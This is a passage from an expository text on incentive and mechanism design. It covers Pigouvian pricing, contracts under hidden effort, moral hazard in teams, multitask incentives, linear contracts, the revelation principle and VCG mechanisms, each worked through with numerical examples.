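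The shifted tax balances the planner's budget at the target, but not elsewhere. A person with no traffic to send could register as a user and collect 12.5. The planner might instead keep the plain tax and split the proceeds equally between the users. Each would then get back half of its own tax, so the effective price would fall to 1.25 and the loads would settle at 5.5. It is better to give each user's tax to the other. User i then pays a net 2.5(x_i − x_j), and the payments add up to zero whatever the users send. Each user still pays 2.5 for an extra unit of its own, so both send 5.

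Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study budget balance when the agents' actions also change a shared system over time, as when emissions add to pollution. If the planner knows the agents' preferences, a family of affine rules can reach the social optimum with payments that sum to exactly zero, and they describe every rule in it.

Balancing the budget is harder if the planner cannot add a constant to the rule. Matt and colleagues note that control theorists in the 1980s generally ignored what the payments cost the leader. In their own model, the planner pays for each unit of help at a price proportional to how far the system has drifted from its desired state. An agent with quadratic costs supplies help until its marginal cost equals the price, so the planner pays twice what the help costs to provide and has no fixed fee to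 recover the difference. The planner therefore has a reason to buy less help than would be best for the two together, and Matt and colleagues expect the outcome to fall short of the social optimum.

Under either tax, a user who sends 5.1 by mistake loses 0.01, the same amount the pair loses. Under the fine, the user loses 1.36 for the same mistake. The fine also does little to deter large deviations, because a user who will pay it anyway may as well send 6.25, which leaves them only 0.04 worse off than complying.

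The rules also differ in how a user responds to the other's mistakes. Suppose a fault cuts user 2's load to 4. The pair then does best if user 1 sends 5.5. Either tax leads user 1 to send 5.25, halfway from 5 to 5.5. Under the fine of 1.6, user 1 does best to send 6.5 and pay the fine. A fine above 6.25 would make 5 a user's best load whatever the other sends, but then user 1 would stay at 5 when it should send more, and a slip to 5.1 would cost it over 6.

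Novikov describes a reward scheme from 2000 that makes compliance each agent's best choice whatever the others do. If an agent carries out its part of the plan, the planner covers its costs, calculated from what the others actually did, and adds a small bonus. An agent that does anything else gets nothing. If everyone complies, the planner pays only their total costs and the bonuses.

A leader may have several suitable affine rules to choose from. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) suggests comparing them by the leader's loss and the followers' punishment if the followers deviate from the desired solution.

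**Threats that are never carried out.** If both users send exactly 5, the planner never collects the fine, so it could set the fine at 100 without changing the predicted outcome. But the users would then never see the planner enforce it. The shifted tax also collects nothing at exactly 5, but ordinary small errors lead to small payments, so the users see the rule at work. Zheng and Basar favour affine rules partly because they lack the "explicit threat property" of rules with a sudden jump. The threat of a fine is still easier to believe than user 1's threat to flood the channel, since collecting money does not hurt the planner.

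### Pigou's principle and what the planner must know

The price of 2.5 is both a user's marginal gain at the target and the harm that an extra unit does to the other user. The two are equal because the target maximizes the total payoff. At such a point, a small change in agent i's action leaves the total unchanged:

∂u_i/∂x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∂u_j/∂x_i = 0.

At the social optimum, an agent's marginal gain must equal the marginal harm to everyone else, so the price that holds the agent there is its externality at that point. This principle comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for taxing activities that harm others and subsidizing those that benefit them. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) define an agent's externality as the marginal cost to society minus the agent's own marginal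 cost. Under this definition, an equilibrium in which each agent's price equals its externality is socially optimal. Tolls on congested roads apply the same idea.

The proof that the planner can reach any target is short because it assumes that the planner already knows what is hard to find out, such as the value of traffic. Suppose the channel's planner set its price of 2.5 believing that a unit of traffic is worth 15, when it is actually worth 16. The best load is now about 5.33. At the old price, the users send 5.4, and the total is only about 0.01 below its maximum of 85.3. The fine of 1.6 fails completely, because both users pay it and send 6.4, the same amount they would have sent with no planner.

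A moderately wrong price can thus still be better than none. In the original channel, any price between 0 and 5 gives a higher total than no price. But if the planner overestimates the harm by more than a factor of two, the total is lower than it would be with no price.

The planner needs to know less if it charges for the harm that actually occurs. Suppose it charges user i ½x_j per unit, where x_j is the other user's actual load, instead of a fixed 2.5. User i's payoff after the charge is 15x_i − x_i² − x_i·x_j, which changes with its load at the rate 15 − 2x_i − x_j. The total changes at the same rate, so each user now has the same incentive to adjust its load as a planner maximizing the total. If traffic is worth 16 instead of 15, the loads settle at the new optimum without any change to the rule.

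This planner needs to know only the interference coefficient of ½. But that number measures how much a user suffers from its neighbour's traffic, which the user knows better than the planner does. If the planner asks, the user has a reason to exaggerate, because a higher figure raises the neighbour's price and so reduces the interference. Maheshwari and colleagues let the planner correct its prices step by step, but their method still requires this information. Their planner does not have to know how the agents adjust their actions, but it must be able to calculate the externality at the agents' current actions.

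Matt and colleagues found that in the simplest version of their model, with one agent and a single quantity to control, the best rule over a long horizon does not depend on the agent's cost, so the planner does not need this private information. The result assumes that the agent considers only its immediate profit and ignores how its actions will affect later payments.

Zheng and Basar also consider a leader who observes only part of what the follower does. For example, a channel operator's meter might record how much each user sends per day but not how the user divides it between morning and evening. The operator can control the daily total with a price, but the user will divide that total however suits it best. Zheng and Basar show that an affine rule can still achieve the best outcome open to such a leader, though that outcome is generally worse than the one the leader could reach if it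 observed everything the follower does.

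## Paying for results when effort cannot be seen

Many planners know less than a channel operator with a daily meter, who at least knows each user's total load. A brand that pays an influencer to promote a product can count the sales, but sales also depend on luck, and the brand cannot tell how much work went into the post. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives this example and also describes an AI agent that produces marketing content, where the client could pay for results instead of the amount of text. In such cases of hidden action, the planner must set payments for results so that effort is worth the agent's while.

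### The cheapest payments that induce effort

In the standard model, the agent chooses an action i, which costs it c_i and leads to result j with probability q_ij. The planner sees the result but not the action, and pays t_j after result j. Both care only about averages. Payments cannot be negative, a condition that economists call limited liability, so the planner cannot fine an agent for a bad result. To find the cheapest way to induce action i, the planner must

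minimize Σ_j q_ij t_j

subject to Σ_j q_ij t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj t_j − c_k for every other action k, and t_j ≥ 0 for every result j.

Like the committed leader, the planner solves one such linear program for each of the agent's actions and picks the action that leaves the planner the most after payment. The program for an action has no solution if the agent can produce the same chances of every result at a lower average cost by choosing at random among its other actions, because then no payments will make it choose that action.

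Take a task that either succeeds or fails. Effort costs the agent 3 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. If the planner pays t_S for success and t_F for failure, the agent works as long as

0.8t_S + 0.2t_F − 3 ≥ 0.2t_S + 0.8t_F,

which simplifies to t_S − t_F ≥ 5. The cheapest solution is to pay nothing for failure and a bonus of 5 for success. (This again assumes that an indifferent agent does what the planner prefers.) Expected pay is 0.8 × 5 = 4, although the effort costs only 3. The planner has to leave the agent the other 1 because an idle agent would still succeed a fifth of the time and collect the bonus.

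Suppose success is worth 6 to the planner.

| | No effort | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the result | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Cost of effort | 0 | 3 |
| Expected pay | 0 | 4 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 0 | 1 |
| Planner's expected payoff | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Effort raises the total payoff by 0.6 but lowers the planner's own payoff by 0.4, so a planner would offer the bonus to maximize welfare but not to maximize profit. Effort is worth its cost whenever success is worth more than 5, but a profit-seeking planner pays for it only when success is worth more than about 6.7.

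The loss would disappear if the agent could put up money of its own. The planner could then pay 4 for success and charge 1 for failure. The gap is still 5, so the agent still works, but expected pay falls to 3 and the planner keeps the whole 1.8. The planner could also sell the task to the agent for 1.8 and let the agent keep the proceeds, as with the channel owner's access fee. The loss in this example therefore requires both hidden effort and an agent that cannot put up money.

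### Risk and extra information

An agent with money may still be risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a safe sum to a gamble with the same average. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies such agents. Suppose the agent values an amount of money w at √w, effort lowers its payoff by 3, and it could get a payoff of 2 elsewhere. If the planner could see effort, it would pay the agent a flat 25 for that effort, since √25 − 3 = 2.

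With hidden effort, a flat wage gives the agent no reason to work. Success must be worth 5 more than failure on the agent's scale, and the cheapest way to do this is to pay 36 for success and 1 for failure. The agent's expected payoff is still 2, but the planner now pays 29 on average, which is 4 more than when effort can be seen. In the earlier example the planner's extra payment was a gain for the agent, but here it benefits nobody because it only compensates the agent for risk.

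A planner can reduce this waste by using other information. Suppose an agent who works fails only when there is a power cut, which happens one time in five, and the planner can see when this happens. It can then pay 25 for a success or after a power cut, and nothing for any other failure. An agent who works always gets 25, so it bears no risk and the planner is back to paying 25. An idle agent would get 25 only two times in five, for an expected payoff of 2, so it does no better than by working.

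Effort has no influence on power cuts. Seeing them helps because it changes what the planner can infer from a failure. Holmstrom's general result is that an extra signal y can improve a contract based on the result x, for both sides, if and only if y is informative. The signal is uninformative when the probability of x and y together, given the action a, splits into two factors,

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

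so that for anyone who already knows x, y adds nothing about a. A coin toss is useless in this sense. A very noisy signal is not, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. The power cut is an extreme case, since an unexplained failure proves that the agent did not work. With most signals the planner can remove only some of the risk.

Holmstrom also describes the best contract. If the planner is indifferent to risk and U is the agent's utility from money, the pay s(x) for result x satisfies

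1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a),

where f is the probability of x (or its density), f_a is the rate at which f changes with effort, and λ and μ are constants, with μ positive. The contract pays more for results that extra effort makes more likely and less for results that it makes less likely. Insurance is one application. If careful driving prevents accidents but has no effect on how much damage an accident does, the size of the damage carries no information about care. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge the driver the same deductible after every accident and cover the rest.

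### Partners who share what they produce

When a team's output falls short, an observer may not even be able to tell whose effort was lacking. Suppose two partners choose efforts e_1 and e_2, together produce e_1 + e_2, and each bear a cost of half the square of their own effort. They can measure the output but cannot write a contract on effort. Their surplus is largest when both choose an effort of 1, which gives 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of ½. Output is then 1 and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares lower the surplus further, for example to about 0.69 when the shares are ¾ and ¼.

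Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced the problem to the requirement that the partners divide exactly what they produce. The proof is short for smooth sharing rules. A partner will choose an effort of 1 only if its pay rises one for one with output at that point. If this were true of both partners, their total pay would rise by 2 for each extra unit of output, but there is only 1 extra unit to share.

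A rule with a sudden drop in pay does not help either. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. In this example, suppose output falls short of 2 by an amount d. Either partner could have caused this by cutting effort to 1 − d, which saves that partner d − ½d². Since pay cannot depend on which partner cut effort, deterring this requires both partners' pay to fall by at least that much, or 2d − d² in total. But the partners have only d less to divide, which is less than 2d − d² for any shortfall below 1.

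Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, the "budget breaker". Each partner gets 1 if output reaches 2, and the outsider takes all the output if it does not. If one partner chooses an effort of 1, the other nets ½ by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less. Both working is therefore an equilibrium, although both idling is one too. When both work, the surplus is 1 and the outsider collects nothing. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

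The partners could not replace the outsider with a promise to destroy the output themselves. Bull (2009) points out in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production* that after a shortfall they would all gain by cancelling the promise and sharing the output. The scheme works only if the outsider is committed to keeping the money.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, objected that this outsider also has a moral hazard, because it profits from failure. In the example, the outsider could offer partner 1 a bribe of 1.5 to cut its effort to 0.99. Output would be 1.99, and the outsider would receive all of it. After paying the bribe, the outsider would have 0.49 instead of nothing, and partner 1 would have about 1.01 instead of 0.5. Partner 2 would have worked for nothing, and would not agree to the contract if it foresaw the bribe. Eswaran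 and Kotwal think this may explain why firms more often pay for supervision, even though using such an outsider would save them the expense.

Later work has not settled whether a better contract can prevent the bribe. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a payment scheme for the principal that removes the incentive to cheat. If the partners can see each other's effort, another option is a contract under which they report who slacked and only that partner is punished. Bull shows that this fails if a secret side contract can depend on the same reports as the main one. Whenever two different sets of reports would lead to different divisions of the same output, some group would gain by paying its members to change their reports. The division can therefore depend only on output, and adding an outsider does not enlarge the set of efforts that the team can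 sustain. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, but they assumed that side contracts could not depend on those reports. The answer depends on how much the colluders can write into an enforceable secret deal, which probably varies a lot between settings.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a budget breaker does not generally achieve the best outcome when agents are risk averse. But such a team may not need one. It can use a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of its members when output is low. The money stays in the team, and members work to avoid a lottery they would probably lose.

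### When the planner can measure only some of the work

So far, effort has had a single dimension. But most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one affects how much attention the agent gives the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests do not measure. Teachers might also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test.

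Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the opponents when the unmeasured task is essential. Suppose a contractor renovating a house divides its time between careful work, which the homeowner cannot measure, and finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can. The contractor doesn't mind working up to 10 hours, and an hour on either task is equally tiring. The result is worth the product of the hours spent on each task. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to split its time as the homeowner asks, and five hours on each task give a value of 25. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for finishing on schedule, the contractor loses some of it with every hour of careful work, so it puts all its time into the schedule and the value falls to zero. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

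This conclusion relies on the two tasks being perfect substitutes in the agent's time. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

α = (B_1 − B_2·C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)).

B_1 and B_2 are the planner's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C_11 and C_22 are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and C_12 is the rate at which it rises with effort on the other. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If there is no measurement error, and if C_11 = C_22 = 2 and C_12 = 1, the formula reduces to B_1 − ½B_2. If the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is then half of what it would be if effort on one did not affect the marginal cost of the other. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable, the best bonus is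 zero, even though the planner measures effort on the first task perfectly. If C_12 is negative, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger than B_1 alone would justify.

The planner can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the planner should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Ownership matters for a similar reason. At the time of their paper, fast-food franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager on commission would have reason to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, whereas an owner looks after it as well as today's sales. The pattern fits the theory, but the comparison was not designed as a test, and other differences between owners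 and managers may contribute to the pattern.

### The case for paying a fixed share

The linear program and Holmstrom's formula both need exact probabilities, which a planner rarely has. Dütting and colleagues add that the resulting contracts can be peculiar. Small changes in the probabilities can change the best contract, which sometimes pays less for a better result. Real contracts often just give the agent a fixed share of the proceeds, an arrangement economists call a linear contract.

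*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) offers a reason for linear contracts. The planner knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, so the planner judges each contract by the worst that could happen. If payments cannot be negative and both sides care only about average payoffs, a linear contract gives the planner the best guarantee.

Suppose the planner knows of one action, which produces 16 for certain and costs the agent 4. If the planner gives the agent half of the output, the agent can gain 8 − 4 = 4 from this action, so it will choose another only if it gains at least as much. The agent's half of the output must therefore average at least 4, and so must the planner's. Now suppose the planner instead offers a bonus of 4.01 for an output of 16 and nothing otherwise, hoping to keep 11.99. The agent gains only 0.01 from the known action. If it also has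 a free action that produces 16 once in 300 tries and nothing otherwise, it will prefer that, and the planner will get about 0.04 on average.

If the known action has expected output R and cost c, a share α guarantees the planner (1 − α)(R − c/α). This is largest at α = √(c/R), which is ½ in the example. Novikov explains that the result holds because under a linear contract the planner receives (1 − α)/α for every unit it pays the agent, so an unknown action that is better for the agent is also better for the planner. Novikov also notes that Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro had earlier derived linear sharing from a different worst-case criterion in a model with quadratic costs.

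*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a planner who knows every action the agent can take and the average result of each, but not the probabilities of the possible results. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the average result, so the planner can predict what the agent will do without them. Zuo proves that for any other contract there is a linear one whose worst case is at least as good, even with several tasks. Zuo first finds an action for which some linear contract, possibly with a constant added, induces that action and never pays less than the original, then constructs probabilities under which the two contracts cost the same. Each task in this model has its own measured result, so the theorem does not help the homeowner who cannot measure careful work.

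A planner who knows the probabilities can lose profit by choosing a contract for its guarantee. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the result is worth 0, 1 or 7. Idling always produces 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. Hard work costs 2 and produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing for a result of 1, which is more likely under moderate effort than under hard work. This contract leaves the planner 3.5 on average, while the best linear contract leaves 3. With n possible actions, the best contract can be up to n times as profitable as the best linear one.

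Carroll's theorem also compares only contracts that the planner chooses without randomizing. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that the planner can improve its guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts, whenever the best single linear contract gives the agent a positive share. This requires the planner to believe that randomizing protects it against the worst case. The contracts it draws from are still linear, so the result undermines only the case for offering a single one.

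### Choosing a team

When a project needs several people, the planner must decide whom to pay as well as how much. Suppose that success is worth 1, that each agent either works or does not, and that f(S) is the chance of success when the agents in the set S work. To keep agent i working, the planner must offer it a share of at least

α_i = c_i / (f(S) − f(S without i)),

which is the agent's cost divided by what its work adds to the chance of success. An agent who adds little is expensive, because it can rely on the others.

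Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 if one of two agents works and 0.8 if both do, and working costs each agent 0.1. If the planner hires both, each adds 0.2 to the chance of success and needs a share of ½, so the planner keeps nothing. If it hires one, that agent needs a share of ⅙ and the planner keeps 0.5. The planner therefore hires one, although hiring both would raise the total value after costs from 0.5 to 0.6.

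This calculation is easy for any given team, but 30 candidates can form more than a billion teams. Dütting and colleagues report that finding the best team is NP-hard even if each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success whatever the others do. They also report that in this case a fast algorithm can come as close to the best profit as the planner likes. If each agent adds less as the team grows, a property called submodularity, fast algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the best profit.

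Agents may also have more than one way to contribute. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives the example of a hospital whose physicians each choose among several treatment protocols. This makes teams harder to analyse. When each agent only chooses whether to work, and contributions are submodular, one member stopping gives the others more reason to work, but when agents can combine several actions, it may give them less. In an example by Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, one agent takes the planner's preferred action for a share of 0.32 while its colleague works, but needs about 0.45 once the colleague stops. The paper gives a fast algorithm that still secures a constant fraction of the best profit in every equilibrium of the contract it chooses. It also proves that no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best profit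 for all submodular teams, even if each agent only chooses whether to work. In both results, the algorithm can look up the chance of success for any combination of actions and find the best combination at given prices.

A limit on total pay can remove even the guarantee of a constant fraction of the best profit. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) considers a startup that must reserve part of its equity for investors, which limits the total share it can give its engineers. The paper constructs teams in which one agent has a good action and a bad one, and everyone else can only work or not. The project is almost worthless without the good action, and the startup can afford to induce that action only if exactly the right half of the other agents also work. The number of possible halves grows exponentially with team size, and no fast algorithm can find the right one,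 so none can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit. A fast algorithm can again guarantee a constant fraction if contributions satisfy a stricter condition called gross substitutes, under which making one action more expensive never leads an agent to drop a different one.

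## Asking agents for information only they have

In each contract in the last section, the planner knew the agent's cost of effort. A planner that doesn't know this can infer it from repeated behaviour or ask the agents. But their answers determine what they get and what they pay, so the planner needs a rule under which lying doesn't help them.

In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its type, and the planner has committed in advance to an outcome and a set of payments for every combination of reports. Let V_i(s, r; θ_i) be the payoff, after payments, of an agent whose true type is θ_i when it reports s and the others report r. The mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if

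V_i(θ_i, r; θ_i) ≥ V_i(s, r; θ_i)

for every true type θ_i, every false report s and every r. Honesty is then best for an agent even if the others lie. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker. The inequality has to hold only on average over r, assuming that the others report honestly and that everyone knows how likely each type is.

Myerson gives an example of a plan that fails even the weaker test. A seller and a buyer speak separately to a mediator about one object. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, each with equal probability, and neither knows the other's value. If the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, the mediator proposes a price halfway between the two reports. A seller with a value of 0 who tells the truth sells at 10 or 50, depending on the buyer's value, and expects 30. If the same seller claims 80, only a buyer with a value of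 100 will trade, but the price is 90, so the seller expects 45.

The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes refusing to let the two trade. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 100, they trade at 50. If the reports are 0 and 20, the price is 20, and if they are 80 and 100, the price is 80, but in these two cases the mediator allows the trade only five times in six. A seller with a value of 0 now expects to gain about 33.3 whether it tells the truth or claims 80, so honesty is a best response. By symmetry, the same is true for the buyer.

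This plan is Bayesian incentive compatible, but honesty is not a dominant strategy. A seller who learned that the buyer had reported 100 would claim 80 and expect 66.7 instead of 50, so the mediator has to keep the reports confidential. To keep the reports honest, the mediator also blocks a trade that would have benefited both sides one time in twelve.

### The revelation principle

A planner can ask agents for their types or use another procedure, such as an auction, a vote or bargaining. Any outcome that agents reach in an equilibrium of such a procedure is also the outcome of a direct mechanism (one that asks agents for their types) in which honesty is an equilibrium. This is the revelation principle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), credits the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973, and Novikov matches the principle with the "fair play principle"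 that Burkov formulated in 1969.

The proof starts with any procedure and any equilibrium of it. Let m_i(θ_i) be the message that agent i sends in that equilibrium when its type is θ_i. In the corresponding direct mechanism, the planner asks each agent for its type, works out the message that an agent of that type would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages. An agent of type θ_i who falsely reports s gets what it would have got by sending m_i(s) in the old procedure. Sending m_i(θ_i) was at least as good for the agent there, so telling the truth is at least as good here. If the old strategies were dominant, honesty is dominant too, and if they were best only on average, the new mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

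The proof of the revelation principle relies on commitment at the step where the planner translates reports into messages. Suppose a seller posts a price of 50 and a buyer answers yes or no. In the direct version, the buyer reports its value and gets the object for 50 if the report is at least 50. A buyer who reports 90 reveals more than one who answers yes. If the seller could then raise the price to 89, the buyer would not report 90. The principle can therefore fail unless the planner commits never to use a report against the agent who made it.

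The revelation principle is useful mainly for proofs and calculations. To find out whether any institution could achieve a given result, we have to examine only direct mechanisms, where the requirement that agents report honestly can be written as a list of inequalities. Other institutions are still useful. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, points out that a procedure with several rounds can need much less communication than a direct mechanism. A direct mechanism may also have dishonest equilibria besides the honest one.

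### Charging agents for the difference they make

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that people would never reveal what a public project was worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and the outcome maximizes collective welfare. In Clarke's version, called the pivot mechanism, the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the harm its presence causes the others.

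Suppose a project is worth 40 to agent 1, 30 to agent 2, and −60 to agent 3. These values sum to 10, so the planner builds it.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 40 | 30 | −60 |
| What the others get from the project | −30 | −20 | 70 |
| What the others would get without this agent | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Payment | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Payoff after payment | 10 | 10 | −60 |

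Without agent 1, the planner would not build, because the other two values add up to −30. Agent 1 changes the decision at a cost of 30 to the others, so it pays 30. By the same reasoning, agent 2 pays 20. Agent 3 pays nothing because it does not change the decision.

Agent 1 cannot gain by lying. The others' reports fix its price at 30. Any report above 30 gets the project built at that price, and any report below 30 stops it. Agent 1 wants the project at that price, and a truthful report gets it built.

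In general, a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges

payment by i = h_i(r) − Σ_{j≠i} u_j,

where u_j is agent j's reported value for the chosen outcome and h_i can be any function of the others' reports. In the pivot mechanism, h_i(r) is the most that the others could have had without agent i. After paying, agent i is left with its own true value plus the others' reported values, minus h_i(r). It has no influence on h_i(r), so it wants the planner to maximize the rest, which is what the planner does if agent i is honest. William Vickrey's auction of 1961 is a special case, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

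The same payments would discourage the user on the shared channel from exaggerating the interference it suffered, because it would have to pay for the traffic its neighbour gave up as a result.

### What to do with the money

The planner in the example collects 50, five times the welfare gain of 10. If it puts the money to good use, the total gain is still 10. If it wastes the money, the three agents are together 40 worse off than they would have been without the project.

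Giving the 50 to agent 3 would give it a reason to overstate its loss, though the transfer seems fair because it would cut that loss to 10. If agent 3 reported a loss of 69 instead of 60, the planner would still build, agents 1 and 2 would pay 39 and 29, and agent 3 would receive 68, for a net gain of 8.

Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a safer refund in 2006, which Conitzer describes in the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*. For each agent, the planner calculates the minimum it would collect whatever that agent reported, and returns an equal share of that amount to the agent. Suppose the planner knows that the project cannot harm agents 1 and 2 and cannot benefit agent 3. It would collect at least 30 whatever agent 1 reported and at least 20 whatever agent 2 reported, so it can return a third of each sum, about 16.7 in all. It can return nothing to agent 3, who could have reduced the total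 collected to zero by reporting no loss. The planner keeps the remaining 33.3.

In other settings the planner collects too little. If the 60 were a construction bill instead of a loss to agent 3, agents 1 and 2 would still pay 30 and 20, which would leave the planner 10 short. Nisan shows that the planner cannot avoid this shortfall while making honesty dominant, building exactly when the benefits exceed the cost, and leaving no participant worse off.

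A planner who gave agent 3 the right to refuse the project would also run a deficit. To keep agent 3 honest, the planner could pay it the 70 that the project is worth to the others. Agent 3 would then accept whenever its loss was below 70, which is when the project should go ahead. Each of the three agents would gain 10, and the planner would lose 20.

The pivot mechanism is also open to collusion. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both report 100. The planner would now build even without agent 1, and even without agent 2, so neither pays anything. Each agent's lie removes the other's payment, so both gain only if both lie. If agent 1 lied alone, it would still pay 30, and only agent 2 would benefit. Here the planner loses 50 but still makes the right decision, because it should have built anyway. But two agents who valued the project at 20 and 10 could get it built in the same way, even though the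 total would be −30.

### The limits on honest mechanisms

VCG mechanisms need money and agents who value it in the same way whatever the outcome. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows how little is possible without payments. It applies to voting rules that involve no randomness, have at least two voters who can rank the outcomes in any order, and allow at least three outcomes to win. If honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets its favourite outcome. Under any other such rule, some voter will sometimes do better by lying, for example by voting for its second choice to keep out its third when its favourite has no chance.

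The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With only two outcomes, majority voting makes honesty dominant. Limiting the possible preferences can also avoid the theorem's conclusion. Suppose three people are choosing a room temperature, and on either side of their ideal, each prefers temperatures closer to it. If their ideals are 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the rule picks the middle report, the person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30. Lotteries help less, as Gibbard showed in 1977. An honest voting rule that uses chance can only draw at random among rules in which a single voter matters or only two outcomes can win.

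Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont found the limit that applies when the planner can use money. If agents can have any type, no mechanism makes honesty dominant, always chooses the outcome with the highest total value, and has payments that always add up to zero. A case with two agents shows why. Let them value a project at a and b, each anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the highest possible total is W(a, b) = max(0, a + b). With a continuous range of types like this, Holmstrom proved in 1979 that every efficient mechanism with dominant honesty is a VCG mechanism. Its payments add up to

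h_1(b) + h_2(a) − W(a, b).

This is zero everywhere only if W is the sum of a function of a and a function of b. Then W(1, 1) + W(−1, −1) would equal W(1, −1) + W(−1, 1), because both sums would contain the same four terms. But the first sum is 2 and the second is 0, so W does not have this form.

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism that balances the budget by using a weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility. It pays each agent what the others can expect to get from the outcome, given only that agent's report. The others' actual reports don't change this amount, so the planner can collect the money from them without affecting their incentives.

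Suppose two agents each value a project at 3 or −1 with equal probability, so the planner should build unless both values are −1. If an agent reports 3, the planner builds for certain, and the other agent expects to gain 1 from the project. If an agent reports −1, the planner builds only when the other values the project at 3, so the other expects to gain 1.5. Each agent receives the amount that matches its own report, and the other agent pays it. When the reports are 3 and −1, the agent that reported 3 pays the other a net 0.5. An honest agent with a value of −1 expects to lose 0.25, but it would expect to lose 1.25 if it claimed 3. Honesty is a best response, and the agents' net payments sum to zero.

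An agent who knows that its value is −1 still expects to lose 0.25 and would rather have no project, so the planner must be able to make everyone take part. The planner must also know the probabilities of the types, which the pivot mechanism does not require.

When participation is voluntary and everyone must agree to a public project, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the group grows, according to a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which reports the result, suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

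For private trades, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the corresponding limit in 1983. One seller has one object, and there is one possible buyer. Each knows only its own value, and the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in the same interval. No mechanism can then satisfy four conditions together:

- They trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.
- Money passes only between the two of them.
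- Honesty is Bayesian incentive compatible.
- Neither of them, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.

The impossibility result depends on the continuous range of values. In the mediator's example, if the object were worth either 0 or 75 to the seller and either 25 or 100 to the buyer, an honest plan could carry out every beneficial trade.

If a buyer's and a seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a sealed-bid procedure does as well as any mechanism can. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for ⅔w + ¼ when its value w is below ¾, and the buyer offers ⅔v + 1/12 when its value v is above ¼. They trade only when v exceeds w by at least ¼. They miss more than two fifths of the worthwhile trades but realize about 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the trades they miss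 are the least valuable.

A planner who wants profit may block trades on purpose. In the academy's example, each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a seller who has no use for the object maximizes expected revenue by refusing any bid below 50. With two bidders in a second-price auction, this minimum raises expected revenue from about 33 to about 42. But a quarter of the time both bidders value the object at less than 50, so it goes unsold even though they value it more than the seller does.

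### Private types and hidden actions together

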